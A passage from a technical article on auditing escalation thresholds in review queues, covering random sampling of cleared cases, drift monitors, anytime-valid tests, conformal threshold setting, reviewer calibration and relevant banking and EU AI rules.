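*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that an operator can't put a useful upper limit on the number of missed exceptions without checking some of the cleared cases or assuming something about them, such as that their scores are still calibrated. Suppose a method calculates the limit from the verdicts on escalated cases and the inputs and scores of all cases. Now imagine a second day that is identical except that every cleared case is an exception. The method receives the same data,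 so it gives the same limit. To be correct on both days, the limit must be at least 98,500, the total number of cleared cases, so it is useless.

### How many cleared cases to check

Lawyers have the same problem when software picks out which documents they read. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) gives their term for the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones, which is "elusion". In the example, elusion is about 0.1% in world A and 0.4% in world B. The simplest way to estimate it is to review a random sample of cleared cases:

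| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed exceptions | 100 | 400 |
| Typical finds in 1,000 cleared cases | 1 | 4 |
| 95% interval for missed exceptions | 2 to 550 | 110 to 1,000 |
| Typical finds in 3,000 cleared cases | 3 | 12 |
| 95% interval for missed exceptions | 20 to 290 | 200 to 690 |

These are exact binomial intervals. If the true exception rate were at the lower end of an interval, a sample of the same size would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many exceptions as we observed. If the rate were at the upper end, the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many or fewer.

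A sample of 1,000 is too small to reliably distinguish the two worlds. In world B, it will contain one exception or none about 9% of the time. With a sample of 3,000, a typical result in either world rules out the other's true figure. The estimate is still rough, since a range of 200 to 690 missed exceptions in world B puts recall between 47% and 75%.

If a sample contains no exceptions, the operator can use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on the miss rate. A miss rate *r* has a (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of producing *n* clean cases in a row, and this chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 clean cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.3%, which still allows 295 missed exceptions a day.

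To rule out 100 or more missed exceptions, the operator would need to check about 2,900 random cleared cases and find no exceptions. Choosing the cases more cleverly can reduce this number, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for any method that assumes nothing about where the exceptions are. Such a method must check about 890 cases on average to have a 5% error rate and give the all-clear 95% of the time when nothing was missed.

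A precise estimate requires far more labels. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96,000 labels. The team in the example, which reviews 1,500 cases a day, would need 64 days to produce them.

### Checking more cases near the threshold

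An operator can get more from the same number of checks by dividing the cleared cases into groups, or strata, and sampling each at its own rate. Suppose 5,000 cleared cases scored just under the review threshold and 93,500 scored further below:

| Group | Cleared cases | Checked | Exceptions found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Further below | 93,500 | 2,000 | 2 | 94 |

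The estimated number of missed exceptions in each group is the group's size times the share of its checked cases that were exceptions. These estimates add up to about 294. Each exception found just under the threshold counts for five missed exceptions, and each one found further below counts for almost 47. An operator who forgot these weights and applied the overall rate of 42 in 3,000 would estimate 1,380 missed exceptions.

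Two finds account for almost a third of the total. One more or one fewer would change the total by 47, and the 95% interval for the lower group alone runs from 11 to 340. Even so, a simple random sample would need about 5,400 checks to be as precise as these 3,000.

The best allocation gives each group a number of checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here that would be about 750 checks near the threshold and 2,250 further below it. The operator doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating them from a small pilot sample in each group.

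If the scores have drifted, the groups will be less useful, but the estimate will still be unbiased, because people decide which cases are exceptions. But every group needs some checks. A test like U.S. Bancorp's, which covered only cases just below the cut-off, can't be used to estimate exceptions further down.

Wei and colleagues tried stratified sampling on 1.7 million public comments, using a simple keyword filter as the moderation system. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best stratification halved the number of labels needed to measure this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the word, so a platform with such a filter could report the 95%.

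Wei and colleagues also labelled 400 visible comments from each of six Reddit forums. They estimated that moderators had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks on r/politics and at most 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers had to count every removed comment as a personal attack.

### Blind review

The calculations so far assume that reviewers of cleared cases make no mistakes. When exceptions are this rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. Reviewers who know that the system cleared a case may defer to it and miss an exception, which lowers the estimate. Calling clean cases exceptions can distort it even more. If a sample of 3,000 contains 12 exceptions and reviewers misjudge 1% of the clean cases, they add about 30 false exceptions to the 12 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported exception, along with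 some of the cases that the first reviewer called clean.

To keep reviewers from deferring to the system, the operator can mix the sampled cases into the normal queue and hide the score and the reason for review. But adding all 3,000 to one day's queue would cut the share of exceptions from 40% to 14%, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that this could shift the reviewers' standard. Adding 100 a day for a month would keep the share at about 38%, but the estimate would be an average for the month, so a sudden change would take longer to show.

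### Using the sample as training data

Random review also provides labels for kinds of cases that the criterion never escalates. Every case has a known chance of being picked, so weighting works on these labels, although it failed on Worldline's fraud data.

A dozen exceptions a month won't improve a model much, so the operator may want to label extra cases of the kinds it has the least data on. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a method for doing this in lending, where labels are also selective. The method uses the model for kinds of applicants whose outcomes are well known, and approves a limited number of the others to learn about them. The limit is set so that even if every exploratory loan goes bad, the overall share of bad loans stays below an agreed maximum.

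The same arithmetic works for a review queue. The queue in the example has 1,500 cases and a precision of 40%, so 600 of the cases are exceptions. If the operator will accept a precision of 35%, they can add 214 exploratory reviews a day, because 600 out of 1,714 is still 35% even if the added cases contain no exceptions.

Keswani and colleagues tested the method on census-style records of 251,000 Californians over 40 rounds of simulated lending. Versions of the method earned an average of 71,500 to 74,700 per round, compared with 71,100 for a model that didn't explore and 75,700 for an unattainable one that had access to every outcome. Results varied by about 12,000 between runs, so exploration had no clear effect on revenue. It narrowed the racial gap in the share of good applicants who got loans from 11 percentage points to between 6 and 8.

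However, the method assumes that the population doesn't change. Once it has enough outcomes for a kind of case, it permanently stops exploring that kind. The operator would have to keep exploring every kind of case if drift is possible.

### What monitors can detect without labels

Many operators avoid the cost of labels by monitoring the inputs and scores instead. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share before:

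PSI = Σ (now − before) × ln(now/before)

The usual rule in finance is that a PSI above 0.2 is a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). Suppose the share of cases with low scores falls from 90% to 85%, the share with middling scores rises from 8% to 12%, and the share above the review threshold rises from 2% to 3%. The review queue has grown by half, but the PSI is only 0.023.

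The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common tool, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which here is five percentage points. With 100,000 cases in each period, any gap above about 0.6 points is statistically significant, so this test would raise an alarm. Neither result shows whether the system misses more exceptions than before.

Changes in the make-up of the queue are often easier to interpret. If the share of posts in one language doubles, or one rule suddenly triggers most of the reviews, the operator knows where to sample. Complaints and how often reviewers overrule the system are useful too, but Solozobov points out that such figures also change with policy, staffing and the season.

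An operator can estimate the number of missed exceptions without labels by adding up the risk scores of all the cleared cases, as in Muric and Minton's formula. Some commercial monitoring software uses the same idea to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. The estimate is reliable only while the scores are calibrated, so it becomes unreliable when they drift, which is what the operator is worried about.

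None of these monitors can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs look the same. Suppose fraud triples among prepaid-card payments that look just like last month's. Every monitor calculates its result from the payments and their scores, which haven't changed, so the result doesn't change either.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives a general proof that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect a change at most 5% of the time if the data it uses has the same distribution before and after the change. This applies even when the inputs change, if the monitor doesn't record what changed. For example, a monitor that records only scores will miss a new kind of payment that gets the same scores as the old kind.

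Monitors that do use outcomes can have the opposite blind spot. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a huge shift in the data that leaves the link between input and outcome unchanged. A monitor that tests whether outcomes still fit the predictions doesn't react to it.

### Tests on late-label data

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 590,540 online purchases from a public fraud dataset. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, artificially changed the data from five later periods, and tracked the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty.

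| What changed | Periods in which monitoring detected it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, Solozobov relabelled so many frauds as genuine that the fraud rate in the final period fell from 3.4% to 0.2%. Every monitor gave the same reading as before, which was inevitable because the monitors never use the labels. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Solozobov counted a change as detected if the reading was clearly worse than for the same period without the change, and a real operator can't make that comparison.

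The companion study, Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), used 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. It can take one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults on such a loan. As before, flipping up to a quarter of the outcomes made no difference to any monitor.

There were also too many alarms this time. With a model trained on 2008 loans and no artificial changes, the PSI for the inputs was 0.51 by 2009, twice the alarm level. From 2012 on, all four monitors stayed above their limits, so further drift couldn't raise the overall alarm any higher. A lender that retrained its model regularly would do better, but its alarms still wouldn't show whether a change in borrowers was harmful.

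Real drift can be just as hard to detect when it does involve the inputs. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor signalled the fall reliably. These monitors raised occasional alarms, but they had also done so before the drift, because they tested 22 inputs at every step and some crossed the limit by chance. A monitor that used labels detected the fall soon after it began if the labels arrived immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. When labels took months or years, as is realistic in mental health, it never raised an alarm during the simulation.

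### Why repeated checks need a different test

An operator who tests a sample of cleared cases every week is also likely to get a false alarm eventually, because a 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test. Over 50 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library, demonstrates this with a simulated customer-service assistant. A language model judges 100 conversations a week, and people also judge 20 of them. The assistant makes things up in 28% of conversations, and the alarm should sound if the rate passes 30%. Calculating a new confidence interval each week produced four false alarms in 50 weeks.

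Statisticians call a test "anytime-valid" if its false-alarm rate stays within the stated limit however often someone looks at the results. One way to build such a test is to place a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the chance that the stake ever grows to 20 times its original size is at most one in 20, no matter how long the betting lasts. The operator can therefore check after every case and raise the alarm when the stake reaches that size.

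To test for world B against world A, the operator checks randomly chosen cleared cases, starting with a stake of 1. The operator multiplies the stake by 4 for each exception and by 0.997 for each clean case. In world A, the gains and losses cancel out on average. In world B, exceptions are four times as common, and the stake reaches 20 after about 1,350 cases on average, or about two weeks at 100 checks a day.

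A monitor that raises fewer false alarms can take much longer to detect a real problem. In a second glide simulation, the rate of made-up answers began to rise after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The anytime-valid monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was already about 55%, even though its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. One reason is that it tracks the average since launch, which didn't pass 30% until about week 25. The longer a system has worked well, the more slowly this average responds. A test of recent cases is better suited to catching sudden failures.

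### Combining a few human labels with many from a model

A language model can judge all the cleared cases for much less than people can, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. "Prediction-powered" methods use a random sample of human labels to correct for this:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *η* × (model's rate elsewhere − model's rate in the sample)

The number *η* sets how much the model's judgements count. Suppose people review 3,000 cleared cases and find 12 exceptions, or 0.4%. The model flags 1.5% of these cases and 1.4% of the other cleared cases, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many suspicious ones. The correction therefore lowers the estimate.

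How much this helps depends on how well the model agrees with people. If the model flagged 10 of the 12 exceptions but also 35 clean cases, setting *η* to 1 would make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The best value would be about 0.2. It would lower the estimate from 394 missed exceptions to about 373 and improve precision as much as 20% more human labels would. When exceptions are rare, even a fairly small number of false flags limits the benefit.

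Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined this correction with an anytime-valid test. At each step, their monitor received one human label and 15 cases labelled by a model. They tested it on an image classifier whose pictures became gradually noisier and on a small language model that began to receive harder questions:

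| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error passed the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with human and model labels | about step 760 | about step 500 |
| Alarm with human labels only | about step 800 | about step 530 |

A monitor without human labels raised no alarm in the image test. In the language test, a monitor that adjusted *η* as it went raised the alarm at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed below the target rate.

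The extra labels saved some time, but most of the delay remained. Errors were much more common in these tests than missed exceptions usually are, so a monitor for cleared cases would need more than one human label per step. Those labels must come from a random sample of the cleared cases, because the correction doesn't work if people label only the cases the system escalated.

### Why operators skip the sample

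Checking 3,000 cleared cases at 5 dollars a review costs 15,000 dollars. That is 1,250 dollars for each exception found in world B, compared with 12.50 in the normal queue, and about 5,000 dollars in world A. A manager who judges reviewers by how many exceptions they find will see the sample as a waste of their time.

If the team can't grow, each random check also replaces the review of an escalated case. At the queue's average precision, a team that makes 100 random checks a day would miss 40 exceptions in the queue and find fewer than one through the checks. The actual loss is smaller because the operator can drop the lowest-scoring cases, but reviewers will still notice it.

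Finding exceptions can also create more work than the staff can handle, as it did at U.S. Bancorp.

If each missed exception costs 250 dollars, as in the earlier example, world B loses 75,000 dollars a day more than world A. That is five times the cost of the sample that can reveal these losses. But only the cost of the sample appears in the review budget straight away.

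## Resetting the criteria

Suppose the random sample shows that the system misses about 400 exceptions a day. Lowering the threshold for review may be the wrong fix. If the score now ranks cases badly, a lower threshold sends reviewers the wrong extra cases. If reviewers have changed their standard, the figure of 400 may be wrong. Re-anchoring means resetting a criterion against a reference that hasn't drifted, and the score, the threshold and the reviewers each need a different reference.

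### Recalibrating the score

To recalibrate a score, the operator collects fresh labels for random cases at every score level and fits a curve that converts the old score into the risk people actually found. The model itself doesn't change. One common curve, Platt scaling, works with the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

Logistic regression finds the *a* and *b* that fit the labels best. If only the base rate has changed, *a* is 1, and *b* multiplies the odds of every case by the same number, as in the Bayes correction. An *a* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards 50%, which helps when the model is overconfident.

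Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It starts from the observed rate at each score level and merges neighbouring levels wherever the rates are out of order.

Take the system in which a review costs 5 dollars and an error 250, so that cases with a risk above 2% should go to a person. People label 2,000 random cases at each of four score levels:

| Stated risk | Exceptions found | Observed risk | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
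|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 48 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 1.5% | 40 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 120 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

True risks are roughly twice the stated ones. Before recalibration, only cases with a stated risk of 3% went to review. Platt scaling adds those at 1.5%, and isotonic regression also adds those at 1%. The labels aren't enough to tell which method is right, because 48 exceptions in 2,000 cases are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1.8% to 3.2%. A mistake here costs little, since a case with a risk of 2.2% has an expected loss of $5.50, hardly more than the cost of the review.

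Platt scaling has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't correct a distortion in only one part of the score range. Isotonic regression can, but it also fits noise when there are few labels, and it gives whole blocks of cases the same score. Neither method can improve the ranking of cases. If payments to small online shops have become risky and other payments with the same score haven't, recalibration assigns both groups their average risk. The operator then has to retrain the model or fit a separate calibration curve to labeled payments from those shops.

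New labels take a lot of work to collect, but old ones can be reused if the mix of inputs has changed and the risk of each kind of case hasn't. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers this situation. Each old label gets a weight equal to its kind's current share of inputs divided by its old share. In the earlier example, Tagalog posts went from a fifth of the total to half, so each old Tagalog label would count 2.5 times and each English one 0.625 times. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and capping them introduces bias. Reweighting won't help if fraudsters have changed how risky a given kind of payment is.

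Labels from targeted checks need weights too. In experiments reported in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), a tenth of the examples were atypical, and audits that favoured them gave biased feedback even before any drift. One of the corrections tested gives more weight to labels from cases that had a small chance of selection, up to a maximum of four. It also takes 5% off the weight of every older label with each new batch, so a label counts half as much after about 14 batches. Reducing the weights of old labels faster would track drift better but leave fewer labels to learn from. This weighting only works if the operator records each case's chance of selection at the time.

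### Setting the threshold from a limit on misses

Once the scores are in order, the operator can choose the threshold from costs, as above, or from a limit on missed exceptions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple procedure for the second approach. Applied to a review queue, it takes *n* labelled random cases and picks the highest review threshold for which

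(missed exceptions in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the largest acceptable share of all cases that are missed exceptions. The added 1 in the numerator assumes the worst about the next case, which nobody has labelled yet.

Suppose the limit is 0.2%, or 200 missed exceptions among 100,000 cases. With 3,000 labelled cases, the formula allows five misses in the sample. In world B, the sample would typically contain 30 exceptions, 12 of them below the current threshold, so the operator lowers the threshold until only five remain below it. With fewer than 499 labelled cases, the formula's result exceeds the limit even if the sample has no misses, so the system has to send everything to review.

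The guarantee holds on average across all the samples the operator might have drawn. A single sample of 3,000 can easily produce a threshold that misses anywhere from about 70 to 390 exceptions a day, with a 45% chance of missing more than 200. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar scatter when they used 1,000 labelled images of the gut to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue a model overlooked. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share overlooked averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. An operator who needs more assurance should choose a stricter limit than the one they actually need to meet.

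The procedure also assumes that sending more cases to review never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The formula doesn't include the size of the review team, and an overloaded team may break the assumption by missing exceptions that it would have caught in a shorter queue.

It also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. The reference here is the sample, which starts to go out of date as soon as the operator draws it.

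### Thresholds that adjust as cases arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption that the future resembles the sample. It adjusts a working limit *α*ₜ after every result:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − missₜ)

Here *α* is the target, missₜ is 1 if the system missed the latest exception and 0 if it caught it, and *γ* sets the size of the steps.

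Suppose the operator wants to miss at most 20% of exceptions, sets *γ* to 0.05, and keeps 99 labelled exceptions from a random sample. By the formula above, a limit of 20% allows 19 of them to fall below the review threshold. When the system misses an exception, the working limit drops from 20% to 16%, and the threshold drops until at most 15 of the 99 fall below it. When the system catches an exception, the limit rises by one percentage point. Four catches therefore undo one miss, and the threshold stays the same on average when the system misses one exception in five.

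Adding up all the steps gives the guarantee. After *T* exceptions,

average miss rate − *α* = (*α*₁ − *α*ₜ₊₁) / (*γT*), with *t* = *T*

The working limit can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the system reviews everything and can't miss. So after 1,000 exceptions, the average miss rate is within about 1.7 percentage points of the target, no matter how the cases have changed.

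That guarantee covers only the long-run average, so single days can be much worse. With 1,000 exceptions a day, a system that misses 13% on nine days and 83% on the tenth has missed exactly 20% overall. If a fraud ring attacks on the tenth day, the average offers little protection. *Careful Judge* (2026), which studies an AI judge that passes hard cases to people, notes that existing methods of this kind often focus on such averages, and that a model that keeps learning while in use adds another source of drift.

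A review queue has a worse problem, because the rule requires data on misses and the queue records only catches. If the operator updates the rule using only the queue's verdicts, every exception counts as caught and raises the working limit by a point. After 80 exceptions, the limit reaches 100% and the system clears everything. This could happen in a single morning in the example, where the queue finds 600 exceptions a day.

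*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) covers the reverse situation, where a system learns the truth only about answers it released. It proves that if the data can change in any way, no procedure that sometimes releases answers can guarantee that the error rate always stays under a limit. The paper attributes the failure of adaptive conformal inference to the missing feedback, so a different step size can't fix it. A guarantee becomes possible if the system also gets labels for the withheld answers, and it relies on the same kind of betting test that can monitor cleared cases.

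Customers can label some of the cases that reviewers never saw. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops a method for learning when a language model should decline to answer, and the method can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in place of the correct answer. It suits cases where customers can recognise a mistake and want to report it. It doesn't suit wrongly granted refunds, which customers have little reason to report.

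A random audit is the safer source, but its results vary too much to use one by one. If people check one cleared case in 50, each miss they find stands for 50 misses, and 50 steps of four points would push the working limit far below zero. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) warns about the high variance of such weights and reduces it by adding predictions from a model. An operator whose exceptions are rare will still have to average many audits before each step, so a self-adjusting threshold will follow slow drift but won't catch a sudden attack.

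### Bringing reviewers back to a fixed standard

All these methods treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. To find out whether the reviewers' standards have drifted, the operator needs cases whose answers don't depend on the current reviewers. A panel of experienced people can agree on answers to a few hundred cases, including many borderline ones, and each reviewer can judge some of them every month without seeing the panel's answers.

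The results separate a reviewer's standard from their skill. Lyu and colleagues used the two usual measures from signal detection theory:

skill: *d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

standard: *c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 84 of 100 reference violations and 16 of 100 acceptable posts in spring, then 93 and 31 in autumn. Skill is 2.0 both times, but the standard has moved from 0 to −0.5, so the reviewer now calls more posts violations. If the autumn figures were 76 and 24 instead, the standard would still be 0, but skill would have fallen to 1.4. That would point to fatigue or harder working conditions, and retraining on the policy wouldn't help.

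People may take more care when they know they are being tested, so the operator can also seed the normal queue with cases whose correct answers are known. Airports do this when their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Anthropic's swapped-in dangerous command was also a seeded case, and it showed whether people would catch such a command, which a 97% approval rate could not show. Seeds have to look like ordinary work and keep the queue's share of exceptions the same. In a queue of 1,500 cases where 40% are exceptions, an operator could add 60 seeds a day, 24 of them exceptions. If the seeded violations are all blatant, they won't show whether reviewers catch subtler ones.

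Double review, in which two people judge the same case separately, reveals when one reviewer has drifted from the others, but not when all of them have drifted in the same way. If the whole team has widened its definition of a violation because violations are rare, two reviewers will both apply the wider definition, and their agreement rate will be high.

The best evidence on correcting a standard comes from visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who published the simulated baggage check in 2007, tried several remedies for the missed weapons without success. They then gave participants short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback, which allowed participants to keep a good standard when targets were rare and feedback was absent.

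The mix of cases used in retraining can affect the standard reviewers learn. In the shape experiment by Lyu and colleagues, only a tenth of the shapes were targets for most of the feedback round, and the feedback left people with a stricter standard even in the next round. A team that gives reviewers feedback only on an ordinary queue, where exceptions are scarce, may therefore teach them to miss more exceptions. The effect of feedback can also wear off. In the colour experiment, the 25 people who had feedback first started the next round with a narrower idea of blue, but still widened it once blue dots became rare. This suggests short, regular sessions with about as many exceptions as ordinary cases. Nobody has shown how long the benefit lasts over months of real review work.

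### When the reference cases go out of date

Reference cases also go out of date, because reviewers come to recognise them and a set from two years ago contains none of this year's frauds. The operator can replace part of the set each quarter and have reviewers judge old and new cases together for a while, so that lower scores on harder cases aren't mistaken for worse reviewing. The panel should not revise its old answers casually, because its own standard may have drifted too.

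A change of policy can make the agreed answers wrong overnight. Son and colleagues describe a way to avoid relabelling everything, which is to record facts about a post separately from the verdict. In their example, a platform for children removes images that show a child together with either a weapon or physical violence:

remove = child AND (weapon OR violence)

If the platform later decides to allow weapons, it can change the formula and recompute every old answer. This works as long as somebody recorded the facts the new policy depends on. What reviewers record can still drift, since they can change their minds about what counts as violence.

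Re-judging old cases shows how much of a change in verdicts comes from the policy and how much from drift. The operator takes 500 old posts, hides the original verdicts, and has reviewers judge them under both versions:

| Verdicts on the same 500 posts | Violations |
|---|---|
| Original verdicts, old policy | 50 |
| New verdicts, old policy | 75 |
| New verdicts, new policy | 100 |

The new policy accounts for 25 of the 50 additional violations. The other 25 appeared under the old wording, so they come from the reviewers. They may not be errors, because today's reviewers may understand the old policy better than their predecessors did. The panel should look at those 25 posts before anyone decides whether they are errors. Reviewers who use the new policy every day will find it hard to set aside, so if possible, people who have never used it should make the judgments under the old one.

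### An owner, an expiry date and a separate budget

These repairs won't happen unless someone is responsible for them, so one named person should own each escalation criterion, with the authority to change it and the duty to explain it. The version history should record the threshold, the model, the prompt and the reviewers' policy, because a change in any of them can alter which cases people see. It should also record the evidence for each change.

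The operator should review the threshold before any new model takes over. They can run the old and new models on the same randomly chosen cases and compare which cases each would escalate. Comparing only the escalation rates isn't enough because the rate can stay the same while the selected cases change, as with the replacements that Zhang and Yang tested. A new prompt is worth testing the same way.

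A temporary threshold should have an expiry date on which the old setting returns unless the owner renews the change in writing. Meta's emergency thresholds of October 2023 had no public expiry date, and the rules that TD Bank switched off for testing stayed off for about a decade. The old setting may no longer be right either, so the expiry date should fall after a fresh sample of cleared cases, which the owner can use to decide on the setting.

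Random checks need their own budget, which managers can't spend on shortening the queue. Otherwise the team will drop the checks in the first busy month. The person who controls that budget also shouldn't have to pay for any extra reviews that the checks show are needed, or bad results may end the checks, as they did at U.S. Bancorp.

### What current rules require

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the supervisory guidance on the risks of relying on models that American banks had used for 15 years. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. The new guidance recommends much of what this section describes: monitoring as products and clients change, recalibrating when results stray from expectations, naming the people responsible for each task, and getting criticism from independent experts.

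The guidance is not binding, however, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that clears alerts, and simple rule-based software, such as a fixed rule that flags transfers above 10,000 dollars. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

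New York State's rules for transaction monitoring are much more specific. Section 504.3 of its banking regulations, in the March 2024 text on Justia, requires regulated institutions to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and to keep analysing whether both are still relevant. Institutions must also control, report and audit changes, and fund the programme adequately. If an institution finds that something needs material improvement, it must document the problem and the planned remedy for the state's inspectors. A below-threshold test in which half the alerts deserve a report would surely require this documentation. The next section, *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*, requires the board or a senior officer to confirm compliance by 15 April each year, and the institution to keep the supporting records for five years.

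The European Union's AI Act has duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. Three articles bear on escalation:

- *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.
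- *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign competent people to oversee them, to monitor how they work, and to suspend them if they present certain risks. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could allow someone to sample cleared cases afterwards.
- *Article 72* requires the system's provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime.

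Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But it will have little practical effect until the postponed dates, because the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must check are also postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

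Systems in use before the new dates generally fall under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. None of the three articles specifies a random check of cleared cases, so a company could assign trained people to every escalated case and still not know what its criterion misses.

### One cycle from start to finish

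The system that handles 100,000 cases a day is in world B, with 400 missed exceptions a day, but the owner of the criterion doesn't know that yet. A complete cycle begins with the reviewers, because every later step uses their verdicts.

1. **Record the settings.** The owner notes the current threshold and the versions of the model, the prompt and the policy, and postpones other changes until the cycle is over.
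2. **Check the reviewers.** Everyone judges a set of reference cases. Two people have become too lenient, so they do a short session with frequent exceptions and immediate feedback, and then take the test again on different cases.
3. **Sample the cleared cases.** Over a month, reviewers check 1,000 cases from the group of 5,000 a day just under the threshold, and 2,000 from the 93,500 further below. They don't know which cases these are, and a second person confirms each exception. They find 40 in the first group and 4 in the second, which suggests 200 and 187 missed exceptions a day.
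4. **Look for a pattern.** Three of the four low-scoring exceptions involve a new product, which accounts for 600 cases a day. Three finds are too few to act on, so people check another 100 cases of this kind. They find 25 exceptions, which implies about 150 a day.
5. **Recalibrate near the threshold.** Of the 200 highest-scoring cases in the first group's sample, 28 are exceptions, or 14%. Of the other 800, 12 are exceptions, or 1.5%. By the cost rule, cases above 2% should go to a person.
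6. **Reset the criterion.** The owner adds a rule that sends the new product to review, and lowers the threshold to take in the top 1,000 of the 5,000 cases just below it.

| | Before | Expected after |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases per day | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Exceptions caught | 600 | 890 |
| Estimated missed exceptions | 387 | 97 |
| Precision | 40% | 29% |
| Estimated recall | 61% | 90% |

The extra 1,600 reviews cost $8,000 a day and should prevent about $72,500 in losses. If the team can take on only 600 more cases, it should start with those from the new product, because a quarter of them are exceptions. The queue manager needs to know in advance that precision will fall. Reviewers will also see a smaller share of exceptions, which could shift their standard again, so the seeded cases should continue.

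These estimates may be somewhat optimistic because the owner picked the new cut-off with the same labels that produced them. The owner has to test them on fresh samples, and one month won't be enough. If about 97 exceptions a day still get through, a month's 3,000 random checks will typically find three, which is compatible with anything from 20 to about 280 misses a day. Three months of checks would typically find nine and narrow the range to between 44 and 184, if nothing drifts in the meantime. The owner therefore sets the rule for the new product to expire just after the third sample.
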